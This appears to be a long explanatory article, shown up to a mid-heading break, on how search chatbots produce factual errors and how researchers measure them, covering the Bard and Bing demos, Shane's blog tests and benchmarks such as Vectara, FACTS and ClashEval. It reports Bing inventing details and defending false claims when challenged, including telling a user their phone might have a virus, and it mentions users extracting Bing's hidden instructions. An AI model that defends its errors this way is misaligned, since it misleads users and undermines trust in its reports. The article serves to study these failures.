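# Hallucination and factual error in chatbots that summarise web search results, and how to measure it

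## How a search chatbot builds an answer and where errors enter

A search chatbot fetches web pages in response to a question and uses a language model, a program that produces text, to write an answer from them. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity work this way when they search, as do the AI summaries that Google puts above its ordinary results. The user gets a finished paragraph, usually with links to the source pages, rather than the ranked list of pages to read that an older search engine returns.

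Companies added search to their chatbots partly to make them more accurate. A model's trained memory is what it can state from its training alone, without any retrieved page. This memory goes out of date because training stops at some date, and it has gaps, which the model often fills with fluent falsehoods. Google tells developers that search lets its Gemini models go beyond their training and reduces such falsehoods. Search does reduce them, but a search chatbot works in several steps, and each step can introduce new errors.

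### From the question to the prompt

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers, has a worked example with a simple question: when was Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, born?

The model does not always search. According to Anthropic, its Claude models search when a request depends on recent or changing information and answer directly when it draws on established facts. For a birth date, a model might do either. Errors can enter when a fact seems settled but has changed since training, because the model then answers from its training even though a search would have found a correct page.

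In the example, the model does search, and it turns the question into the query "claude shannon birth date", which leaves little room for error. Other queries include details the user did not give. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on immune cells. ChatGPT searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", although the researcher had not mentioned a year. If the model adds the wrong year, the search favours old news, and the reader may not be able to tell from the answer. ChatGPT may also add a city that it infers from the user's internet address, and a VPN can make that location wrong. These are wrong-query errors, in which the system answers a slightly different question from the one the user asked.

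The retrieval step then finds pages, or passages from them, and passes them to the model. In the Shannon example, it returns a Wikipedia article and the date the article was last updated. The right page may be missing from the results, or the system may return an outdated one. The update date is only a partial safeguard, because an editor can change one line and leave an outdated sentence beside it. Retrieval can also return a page that is false, whether by mistake, as a joke or because someone planted it deliberately.

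The system then selects passages for the prompt, the text the model receives as input. Basic web search on Anthropic's platform loads every result into the prompt. In newer versions, the model first writes a small program to filter the results. According to Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026), irrelevant text makes answers worse, and filtering raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp, a test built from facts that are deliberately hard to find. Both runs used the same model, so the gain came from how the system handled the search results. A filter can also remove text that the answer needs.

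A passage's meaning can be reversed when its context is lost. Memon and West (2024), in *Search engines post-ChatGPT*, tried variants of one query on the trial version of Google's AI summaries in November 2023. For "problems with abortion", the system produced a credible answer with suitable sources. For "problems with abort", it produced a claim that women who had ended a pregnancy ran four times the risk of infection and 2.4 times the risk of haemorrhage after birth. The summary cited an article in the Texas Tribune, a news site, that contained both figures. In the article, however, the higher risks applied to women whose waters had broken too early and who had *not* ended the pregnancy, compared with women who had ended it, so the summary reversed the finding. An outside observer can't tell whether the system cut the comparison off before the model received the passage, or the model had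 the whole paragraph in its prompt and misread it.

### Writing the answer and attaching citations

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* explains that the weights start out random. The model then predicts the next token of a real text, and each wrong prediction shifts the weights slightly towards the pattern that would have got it right. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are often good. This process doesn't store facts with their sources, as a database would. When the chatbot retrieves a page, the model processes it as additional text. The page makes words that fit it more probable, but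 the weights still influence every choice, and the model never has to copy the page.

Some facts leave a model little to go on except a guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and requested an answer only if the model knew it. They got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. Their explanation uses a reduction: treat the model as a judge of whether a statement is valid, by checking whether it gives the statement a probability above some threshold, and test that judge on an even mix of true statements and random errors. Then

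error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible wrong ones (for a birthday, one date against 364), and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which is usually little after the first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern. A model that has not met a particular one cannot tell the true date from the others, its misjudgement rate is high, and the bound forces errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

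That result applies to a model that has completed only the first stage of training, and it holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. Companies then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty. In a later version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) count retrieval among the effective remedies but add that the problem persists in the best models.

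For a search chatbot, this matters most when the search does not return the answer. An older search engine would report no match. When Memon and West asked Perplexity and Arc Search about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", a theory that does not exist (Jevin is West's first name), both systems produced a confident account of it, with citations. Such invention can also happen when the chatbot has retrieved a good page, as when Microsoft's Bing made up financial figures in its first public demonstration.

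When a page contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may answer from either. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts of the form "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. Over 47,299 such prompts, the models gave the capital learned in training about 30% of the time on average. The figure was 58% when the prompts concerned official languages instead of capitals. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. Rewording the question while keeping the false statement the same could change a model's result by 80 percentage points or more.

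This figure should not be read as the rate at which search chatbots override their sources, because the models were small by current standards and a bare falsehood about Poland is not much like a web page. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models moved towards the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single source in at least 94% of cases. Models therefore usually follow a clear page. An irrelevant page can also do damage. The same paper cites work by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which models disregarded their trained answer in more than 60% of cases when unrelated text preceded the question.

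In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) could switch a model between copying from the prompt and recalling from its weights by adjusting its internal signals at chosen layers. Switching it to copying was easier than switching it to recall. The same model can therefore produce an answer either way, and which way it produces a given word depends on details that users don't see.

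A model that uses the page can still misread it. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, illustrate this with an imaginary company that reports revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. The model's summary gives the correct revenue but wrongly adds that the company exceeded expectations.

The last step is adding citations. In Anthropic's example, the chatbot answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. It cites the Wikipedia article with a link and an extract, which the system limits to 150 characters. The extract includes his dates and the start of a list of his professions, but not his birthplace. It therefore confirms only the birth date, though a reader who opens the article may well find Petoskey there.

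Google's system attaches each link to a specific part of the answer. When asked who won the Euro 2024 football championship, Gemini gives a two-sentence answer that cites Al Jazeera for the result of the final and UEFA, the sport's European governing body, for the statement that this was Spain's record fourth title. The links show readers where to check each claim, but a cited page may not support the claim, and readers cannot tell without opening it. OpenAI advises its users to open the cited pages and warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

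### True, supported, or both

Checking an answer involves asking whether each claim is true and whether the sources support it, two questions that people often confuse. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, which is true but contradicts the passage. A researcher who studies summaries might mark this reply as an error, while one who studies factual questions might not.

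All four combinations can occur with a single claim. Suppose a search chatbot cites one page for the claim that the fictional Velmar Bridge opened in 1932.

| | The cited page gives 1932 | The cited page does not give 1932 |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932 | True and supported | True but unsupported: the date may come from trained memory, and the link does not help a reader check it |
| The bridge opened in 1934 | False but supported: the page is wrong and the answer repeats it | False and unsupported: the model misread the page or made the date up |

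Factual errors are the claims in the bottom row, wherever they came from, and unsupported claims are those in the right-hand column. Checking only citations, as with the measures citation recall and citation precision, misses the misdated bridge whenever the page has the same wrong date, and a useless link attached to a correct date gets through if only facts are checked. Since one sentence can hold several claims, such as Shannon's date and birthplace, careful checkers first split an answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements they can check one by one.

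Two faults are missing from the table, and one is omission. An answer can leave out a fact that would have changed the reader's mind even when every claim in it is true and supported. The programmer Simon Willison described this problem in February 2025 when writing about a ChatGPT feature that compiles long research reports. He pointed out that a user can catch most invented claims by checking the references, but cannot easily spot a detail that never turned up in the searches.

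The other case is an answer that used to be true. Fouilhé and colleagues mention the statement that Argentina's men are football world champions, which was correct from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A page from 2023 fully supports it. In the table, the statement can only be classed as false but supported, alongside hoaxes and misprints, even though the page was correct when it was written and the error came from using it too late.

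### The dispute over "hallucination"

Researchers have used "hallucination", the usual word for these errors, in different senses. According to Liu and colleagues, machine translation specialists used it for output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. As chatbots spread, it came to mean fluent content that is factually wrong, though some authors still use it for content the source does not support.

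In its broad use, "hallucination" now includes errors that the model did not originate. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, counts it as a hallucination when Google's AI summary repeated an April Fool's story about bees powering computers. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist quoted by Willison, objected to this kind of usage in September 2025. He wrote that the word had described things made up out of nothing until people began to apply it to any error or imperfect summary, which left it "nearly worthless". His example was a Google answer that accurately summarised pages containing misinformation.

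In December 2024, Google's AI summary included a false announcement of a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*, with a release date taken from a wiki of fan-made ideas. Willison called this a hallucination, and readers objected that the model had summarised the text it received, as it was supposed to. He agreed about the model but still applied the word to the system as a whole, because the system gave the public false information. That usage is reasonable, but it doesn't help identify which step failed.

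Others prefer a different term or a narrower one. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that "confabulation" is the better metaphor. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" for a subset of errors, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that the same question gets the right drug target on one run and a wrong one on the next. The paper considers it unhelpful to group these with errors that a model learned from bad data. Astral Codex Ten prefers "shameless guesses", on the grounds that "hallucination" suggests madness and a student bluffing in an exam is a closer comparison. Memon and West say that a language model is in a sense always hallucinating, but they decline to use the word for the Texas Tribune mix-up, in which the system lost the context but created nothing new.

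Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ban or replace the term "hallucination". They ask anyone who counts hallucinations to state what they treat as the truth, what information the model was given, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Many published counts omit at least one of these details.

From here on, "hallucination" is used narrowly to mean a claim that the model made up, found neither in its sources nor in fact. The account of Jevin's theory is a hallucination. The *Encanto* release date is a factual error that a page supported. The abortion figures are both a factual error and an unsupported claim, which the model assembled from numbers on the page. Many researchers use "hallucination" for all three, and their results appear below with a note of what they counted.

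## Bard's and Bing's first public demonstrations

Google and Microsoft announced their rivals to ChatGPT one day apart in February 2023. Both demonstrations included wrong answers, even though the companies had chosen the examples themselves. Astronomers noticed Google's best-known error, a single sentence, within two days. Microsoft's demonstration contained far more errors, including a faulty summary of a document that was open on the screen, but nobody published a detailed check for almost a week.

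### Bard and the first picture of an exoplanet

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the chatbot Bard on 6 February in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023). He suggested, among other things, using it to explain the discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old, and a short animation on Twitter showed Bard doing so. According to The Verge's *Google's AI chatbot Bard makes factual error in first demo* (2023), one of the three bullet points in Bard's answer credited Webb with "the very first pictures" of any planet beyond the solar system.

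Webb launched in 2021. Astronomers took the first picture of an exoplanet, a planet outside the solar system, in 2004, when they photographed 2M1207 b with the Very Large Telescope in Chile. NASA's *2M1207 b* (2010) shows the image and reports that another year of observations confirmed the object was a planet. Bruce Macintosh, the director of the University of California Observatories, pointed out on Twitter that he had imaged an exoplanet 14 years before Webb's launch. Digital Trends quoted another user, who noted that a simple Google search would have exposed the mistake.

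Reuters reported the error on Wednesday 8 February, shortly before Google presented more of Bard at an event in Paris. By midday, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had fallen from $108 to about $99, according to Fortune (2023). The shares fell by as much as 9%, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value. The Reuters story, which RTÉ published as *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong*, blamed both the error and the Paris event, where Google gave no details of how or when it would add Bard to its search engine. Microsoft had shown a rival product the day before. Later accounts often attribute the whole loss to the telescope error, but it isn't possible to tell from the share price how much of the loss the error caused.

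Bard's error may have come from a true statement. In September 2022, NASA (2022) announced that astronomers had used Webb to photograph an exoplanet directly for the first time. The headline called the picture "Its First-Ever Direct Image of Distant World", where "its" refers to Webb. Dropping "its" turns the announcement into Bard's claim. The same page contradicts that claim, because it says the Hubble telescope had already taken direct images of exoplanets. Astronomers had also already photographed the planet in Webb's picture, HIP 65426 b, with the Very Large Telescope after discovering it in 2017.

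The wording fits this explanation well, but the explanation is still a guess. Nobody has found the source of Bard's sentence, and the model could equally have drawn on a news story that already omitted the qualification.

Some articles about the error made similar mistakes. Vice's *Bing's ChatGPT-Powered Search Has a Misinformation Problem* (2023) called Bard's sentence "technically correct" because Webb had taken the first image of one specific exoplanet. Payload's *BardAI Incorrectly Answers JWST Question* named that planet as HIP 65426 b, but the earlier pictures of it show that Webb's was not the first. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, wrote that Bard had credited Webb with *discovering* the first exoplanet and that the first was really discovered in 2004, but astronomers had known of exoplanets since the 1990s.

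### Whether Bard was searching

If Bard had retrieved NASA's page, it summarised a correct source inaccurately. If it had retrieved nothing, it relied on what it had learned in training, and the error is little evidence of how search chatbots perform.

At the launch, Google wrote that Bard "draws on information from the web", which could mean that it searched the web live or only that it was trained on web text. *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) treated Bard as a web-powered chatbot comparable to Bing, but noted that neither company had released full details.

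Google's later statements, by contrast, distinguished Bard from search. *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* (Elias, 2023) draws on a recording of a staff meeting on 2 March. Jack Krawczyk, the product lead, told employees that "Bard is not search", and Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of engineering for search, described the two as separate. Later that month Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain. Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback* called it "a direct interface to an LLM" (large language model). A "Google it" button suggested queries and opened ordinary search in a new tab.

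That description suggests that the March version of Bard had no live retrieval, but it doesn't cover the version demonstrated in February. When employees at the staff meeting asked what had gone wrong in that demonstration, Krawczyk gave no direct answer. Bard's sentence is a factual error, but it is still unclear whether Bard was using search results when it made the error.

Google told reporters that the mistake showed the need for rigorous testing, which it was starting that week with outside testers. Google's leaders also urged all employees to spend a few hours testing Bard and rewriting its wrong answers. By July the company was advising people to check Bard's answers against Google's search engine. Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, told the BBC that Bard was not really the place to look for specific information (Prakash, 2023, *Google U.K. boss says you can't trust its chatbot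 Bard*).

### Bing and the Gap report

Bing's chatbot did retrieve search results. Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* describes a component that wrote search queries based on the conversation and passed the results to an OpenAI model. Microsoft called this "grounding" and presented it as a way to reduce inaccuracies. The chatbot also appeared in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, where it could work from the page the user had open. In its launch announcement of 7 February, Microsoft suggested using the sidebar to summarise a company's long financial report and then compare the company's results with a competitor's in a table.

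In Microsoft's demonstration, Yusuf Mehdi, an executive at the company, opened the investor pages of Gap, the clothing retailer, and asked Bing for the key takeaways from its results for the third quarter of 2022. He called the summary "a massive time savings", according to *Microsoft's Bing AI made several factual errors in last week's launch demo*, a CNBC article carried by South Western Times.

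Dmitri Brereton, an independent search researcher, compared the summary with the report line by line in dkb.blog's *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023), published six days after the launch. He told CNBC that he hadn't been looking for errors but found them when he looked more closely to compare the two companies' presentations. CNBC also checked the figures against the report, as did Zhao and colleagues.

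| | Bing's summary | Gap's report |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $4.04 billion, up 2% | $4.04 billion, up 2% |
| Adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% before adjustment) |
| Adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% (4.6% before adjustment) |
| Adjusted diluted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 before adjustment) |
| Sales outlook | Full-year growth "in the low double digits" | Fourth-quarter sales could fall by a mid-single-digit percentage |
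| Outlook for operating margin | About 7% | None given |
| Outlook for earnings per share | $1.60 to $1.75 | None given |

The errors differ in kind. The 37.4% gross margin is in the report, but Bing mislabelled it. Bing gave a sales outlook of growth when Gap was warning of a decline. Its summary also described Gap as reaffirming a full-year forecast that the company had withdrawn in August. The margin and earnings forecasts appear nowhere in the report.

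The 5.9% operating margin isn't in the report either, and both Brereton and Zhao and colleagues describe it as made up, but it may come from an incomplete adjustment. Adjusted figures leave out one-off items, and Gap had two that quarter: an $83 million gain from selling a British distribution centre and a $53 million charge related to Yeezy Gap, a clothing line. Removing the gain and adding back the charge turns the reported operating income of $186 million into $156 million, or 3.9% of sales. Adding back the charge without removing the gain gives $239 million, or 5.9% of sales. The match may be a coincidence, since outsiders can't see how the model produced the number. The $0.42 has no such obvious explanation.

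Mehdi then asked for a table comparing Gap with the sportswear maker Lululemon. Bing gave Lululemon a gross margin of 58.7% instead of 55.9%, an operating margin of 20.7% instead of 19.0%, and diluted earnings of $1.65 a share instead of $2.00. Its figures for Lululemon's cash and inventory were correct, but it gave Gap $1.4 billion in cash instead of $679 million and $1.9 billion of inventory instead of $3.04 billion.

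Zhao and colleagues reported that half the table was wrong, with three errors among the six figures for each company. For Gap, they listed operating margin, earnings and cash. Brereton and CNBC also found an error in Gap's inventory figure, which brings the total to four errors for Gap and seven in the table.

A week into the public trial, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a plan to send the model four times as much grounding data for questions that need exact facts, "such as numbers from financial reports". Microsoft did not link this to the Gap summary, but the plan suggests that too little text from such documents was reaching the prompt. If so, the step that selects passages for the model was partly at fault.

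Missing text would explain why the model lacked a number, but not why it gave a different one. Bing apparently had instructions not to do this. Several users got the chatbot to print what looked like its hidden instructions, and *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces one copy. The instructions directed the model to use only facts from the search results and to add nothing of its own when those results were insufficient. The chatbot could have invented this text, but other users obtained nearly the same text by different methods. If the instructions were genuine, the model did not follow them reliably. Researchers have since run experiments on why models depart from the pages they summarise.

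### Poets, nightclubs and a vacuum cleaner

Microsoft's other examples relied on ordinary web searches. Bing's list of top Japanese poets included Gackt, a rock star. The Wikipedia article it cited describes him as an actor, musician and singer, and Zhao and colleagues found nothing in it about poetry. Bing also gave birth and death dates for Eriko Kishida that conflicted with the cited source, and called her a playwright and essayist. The sources Zhao and colleagues consulted describe her as a children's author and translator who lived from 1929 to 2011.

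Pixel Envy's *Bing Also Flubs Its Demos* describes a similar confusion in a music quiz that Bing produced from one of Microsoft's suggested prompts. The answer Bing gave to one question, about which artist had released *Future Nostalgia*, *Confessions on a Dance Floor* and *Chromatica*, was Dua Lipa. She made only the first. Madonna made the second and Lady Gaga the third.

In another example, Bing planned a trip to Mexico City and recommended places to go at night. Zhao and colleagues compared the opening hours it gave with those on restaurant and travel sites.

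| | Bing's answer | Hours listed online |
|---|---|---|
| El Almacen | Tuesday to Sunday, 5 pm to 11 pm | Tuesday to Sunday, 7 pm to 3 am |
| El Marra | Thursday to Sunday, 6 pm to 3 am | Thursday to Saturday, 6 pm to 2:30 am |
| Guadalajara de Noche | Daily, 8 pm to 3 am | Daily, 5:30 pm to 12:30 or 1:30 am |

This evidence is weaker than the Gap comparison, because a listing site can show outdated hours, whereas a company's own report is the definitive source for its margin. Checkers also looked at different things. Brereton praised the entry for Guadalajara de Noche as the first accurate one on the list, but he was judging the description of the place. His main objection to the El Almacen entry was that Bing called the bar rustic and charming without mentioning that it is one of the oldest gay bars in the city. Bing also stated that the bar had no ratings or reviews yet, when Google alone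 had about 500.

Bing also seemed at first to have invented drawbacks for the Bissell Pet Hair Eraser Handheld Vacuum. It listed weak suction, enough noise to scare pets and a short, 16-foot cord, citing an article from HGTV, a home improvement channel. Brereton opened the article, found no mention of suction problems or noise, and saw that the vacuum had no cord. He wrote that the information was "completely made up" and joked that Bing should expect a libel suit.

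Brereton later added a correction saying that Bissell also sold a corded vacuum under the same name, and that version might well be noisy. Bing had apparently attached facts about the corded model to a citation for the cordless one. This is a wrong-subject error, in which a fact about one thing is presented as a fact about another. Brereton was still right that the citation did not support the claim, but he was wrong to call the details invented. He had checked the article and an Amazon review that praised the vacuum as quiet, but had missed the corded version.

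Vice and Willison had already repeated his original version, and Willison later added an apology to Bing. Website Planet's *AI-Powered Bing Makes Errors in Demo Just Like Rival Bard* said that even an AI researcher had struggled to find the missing information. Checking this answer carefully takes two searches, one to see whether the cited page contains the claim and another to see whether the claim is true of anything else with that name.

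### A first count

Zhao and colleagues sorted Bing's errors into three types. Some claims conflicted with the cited source, as with the 5.9% margin. Others, such as Gap's supposed earnings forecast, did not appear in the source. The rest had no cited source and disagreed with several web pages, a description that fits the nightclub hours. Checking only the citations would miss errors of this last type.

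In an early attempt to count such errors in a search chatbot, Zhao and colleagues examined 12 of Microsoft's demonstration examples and found at least 21 places where Bing had produced content with no basis in its reference sources. They did not report how many statements the 12 answers contained, so the count cannot be converted into an error rate. Some of the unsupported content may also have been true. Microsoft chose the examples and had reason to show good answers, so Bing might do worse in ordinary use, but this sample is not enough to estimate how much worse.

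Zhao and colleagues also noticed omissions. Bing's list of supplies for making a child's guitar from a cardboard box included a tissue box, a cardboard tube, rubber bands, paint and glue, but left out the scissors, construction paper and several other supplies on the cited page. They discussed this omission separately from the 21.

### Shane's test on her own blog

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, asked Bing about her own posts. She knew what they contained, so she could spot examples that had never appeared in them more easily than most checkers could.

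She first asked Bing for examples of posts. It described real ones, including a post about paint colours named by a language model, but mixed in a colour and a chat-up line that she had never published. When she asked for more colours, Bing listed ten, four of which had never appeared on the blog. Most of its descriptions of the colours were also wrong. In another answer, Bing got the gist of her most recent post, about ways to persuade a large AI, but invented every example it gave.

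When Shane objected, Bing often made up more details to support its earlier inventions. She pointed out that the colour "Dull Lavender" had never been on the blog. Bing apologised, then attributed the colour to a neural network that used a different colour encoding. Shane had once run such an experiment, but it had produced none of the names Bing listed.

In another exchange, Bing referred to a nonexistent post about the television series *Battlestar Galactica*. When challenged, it said the post was in a separate newsletter, which did not exist either, and supplied a long excerpt on request. The citation for the excerpt led to Shane's post about Galactica, an AI system from Meta that had also become known for making things up. Retrieval probably found that page because of the shared word "Galactica", but the excerpt is a hallucination in the narrow sense.

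In screenshots that Willison reproduced, a Reddit user asked Bing where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. Bing replied that the film would come out in December 2022, although it gave the current date as 12 February 2023. When the user objected, Bing changed the year to 2022 and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. Willison thought the screenshots were probably genuine because they resembled other people's experiences.

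Shane estimated that every response she got contained at least one made-up fact. She did not publish a full count, and questions about a niche blog full of invented names may be unusually hard. She argued that the chatbot defended its errors when challenged because it was continuing the dialogue in the style of its training text, where people challenged in internet arguments usually respond with more evidence for their side. This is plausible, but she did not test it.

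### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft accepted that there were errors. It told CNBC that it had analysed Brereton's findings, that it expected the system to make mistakes during the preview period, and that feedback would help the models improve. It told Vice that the demonstration had used a preview version and that the model had already improved. Microsoft also used a disclaimer in Bing to warn users of "surprises and mistakes" and ask them to check the facts.

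According to Microsoft, 71% of the feedback on Bing's AI-written answers in the first week was a thumbs up. This measures how much users liked the answers, and most would not have opened a source before giving a rating. Mehdi, for example, had said "look how amazing this is" about a table in which seven of the twelve figures were wrong.

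## How faithfully a model follows the page it is given

Bing misreported Gap's results while the company's report was open in the browser, but outsiders could not tell whether the model had received the whole report or only fragments of it. Researchers can remove that doubt by putting a document in the prompt themselves, without a search, and comparing the model's answer with the text. Some ask for a summary of an ordinary document. Others alter the document so that it contradicts what the model learned in training, or ask a question that the document does not answer.

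Recent models repeat a plain false statement from the prompt almost every time, yet they also add unsupported details to summaries of ordinary articles. Models also often answer questions that the document leaves open.

### Summaries of a supplied document

Vectara, a company that sells AI search software to businesses, has published a leaderboard of summarising errors since 2023. Metz reported the first results that year in *Chatbots may 'hallucinate' more often than many realise*. The company gave chatbots news articles to summarise and used another language model to check the summaries for added information. It estimated that OpenAI's systems invented information about 3% of the time, Meta's about 5%, Anthropic's Claude 2 more than 8% and Google's Palm chat 27%.

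One of the articles described plants that police had found in a warehouse near Ashbourne, in what they called an elaborate grow house. Palm chat's summary called them cannabis plants worth an estimated £100,000. The model made up the value. The inference that the plants were cannabis is probably correct, but the passage does not mention cannabis.

By late 2025 the best models on the leaderboard had similar scores, and Vectara replaced the original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 new ones. The new articles cover fields such as law, medicine and finance, and are up to 32,000 tokens long. About half are dense texts, such as a manual on how a chip's pins set its start-up mode. Vectara prompts the model to use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary under a fifth of the original length.

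A detection model called HHEM then scores each summary from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, which here means the summary contains any content the article doesn't support. The published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals to summarise don't affect this rate, so a model could improve its position by refusing the hard articles. The leaderboard therefore also reports how many articles each model summarised.

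In the first results from the new articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its strongest model, reached 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They may draw more inferences of the "cannabis" kind, which the prompt forbids, or write longer summaries with more chances for an unsupported claim, but Vectara's results do not show which explanation is right.

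The articles and the prompt both changed, so the higher rates do not mean that models have become worse since 2023. Models made more errors on longer and more complex articles, and the new collection has many more of them.

The grader may also be unreliable. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Metz that the hallucination detector "could be fooled — or hallucinate itself". *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) examined HHEM and other automatic graders and proposed an alternative called FaithJudge. FaithJudge receives examples of errors that people have marked in other models' responses to the same article, and it agrees with human judges noticeably more often than the existing methods. Vectara also sells its detector, so it has a commercial interest in the problem as well as expertise.

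Google DeepMind runs a similar test, FACTS Grounding, with a wider range of tasks. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind launches new AI fact-checking benchmark with Gemini in the lead*, these include summarising, answering questions and rewriting passages, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. *Google's DeepMind Aims to Fix LLMs' Lying Ways* reports that the original version had 860 public examples and 859 that Google keeps private so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

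According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, judge models grade each response in two steps. They first check whether it addresses the user's request, and then whether the document fully supports it. The first check matters because an evasive reply can be faithful to the document but useless. The test averages the scores of several judges because a judge may be biased towards models from its own family.

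*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a second version with improved judges. It also gives the same models' results on questions that required a search tool.

| Model | Passed the document test | Answered search questions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% |
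| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 73.2% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 62.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 74.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor by 20 percentage points on the search questions but scored five points lower on the document test, a difference larger than the margin of error. OpenAI's o3 did well with search but failed nearly two thirds of the document tasks. A model can therefore be good at finding the right answer but poor at staying within a text, and improving the first skill does not automatically improve the second.

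Even the best model in the table failed about a quarter of the document tasks. That is much worse than Vectara's 3% to 14%, but a response can also fail FACTS by missing the request, even if it stays within the document. Google built the test and its own models hold three of the top four places, so some caution about the ranking is reasonable. Both sets of results describe the field in late 2025, and companies have since released newer models.

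### Pages that contradict trained memory

A summarising test treats the document as correct, so it never penalises a model for following it, but web pages can be wrong. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how models respond when the page and the model's memory disagree and either may be right.

Researchers collected nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, sports records, recent news, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contains the answer. They first asked each model the question alone, to learn what it would answer from memory. Then they asked again with the passage, sometimes intact and sometimes with the answer changed. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifted years by up to a century, and replaced names with variants that ranged from slightly different to comical.

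The two groups of cases that matter are those where the model's memory was right and the page was wrong, so the model should have ignored the page, and those where the reverse was true.

| Model | Copied a wrong page over a right memory | Kept a wrong memory over a right page | Right answers, averaged over both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% | 66% |
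| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% | 54% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% | 50% |

In the remaining cases the answer matched neither source. For Claude Opus, Wu and colleagues give figures in their text (15.7% and 2.1%) that are half those in the table, apparently because they count the errors as a share of both groups together.

The last column shows why a model should not always rely on the page or always rely on its memory. A model that always copied the page would average 50%, because it would be right only in the cases where the page was right. Always answering from memory would also average 50%, with correct answers only where the page was wrong. To do better, a model has to tell a good page from a bad one. Llama 3 did no better than either rule, and Claude Opus, the best of the six, was still wrong in a quarter of cases.

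Models rejected some incorrect pages, mostly those with absurd errors. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. The correct figure in the test was 30 mg, which GPT-4o gave when shown the unaltered page. When the page listed 300 mg, it answered 20 again, but when the page listed 45 mg, it answered 45. In a tennis question, it rejected "Sandy Bubbleyumya" in favour of the correct name, Sandy Gumulya, but accepted "Sandra Gumulya". The errors it copied were therefore the ones a reader would be least likely to notice. Models were also more likely to copy the page when they had assigned a low probability to their own answer.

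The reference answers can also be wrong. GPT-4o wrote the questions and extracted the answers, and one example in the paper gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as about 49 seconds, an impossible speed of roughly 200 metres a second. Adding four more documents to the prompt made GPT-4o and Claude Opus less likely to copy the false one, but lowered their overall accuracy.

### What newer models do with a false page

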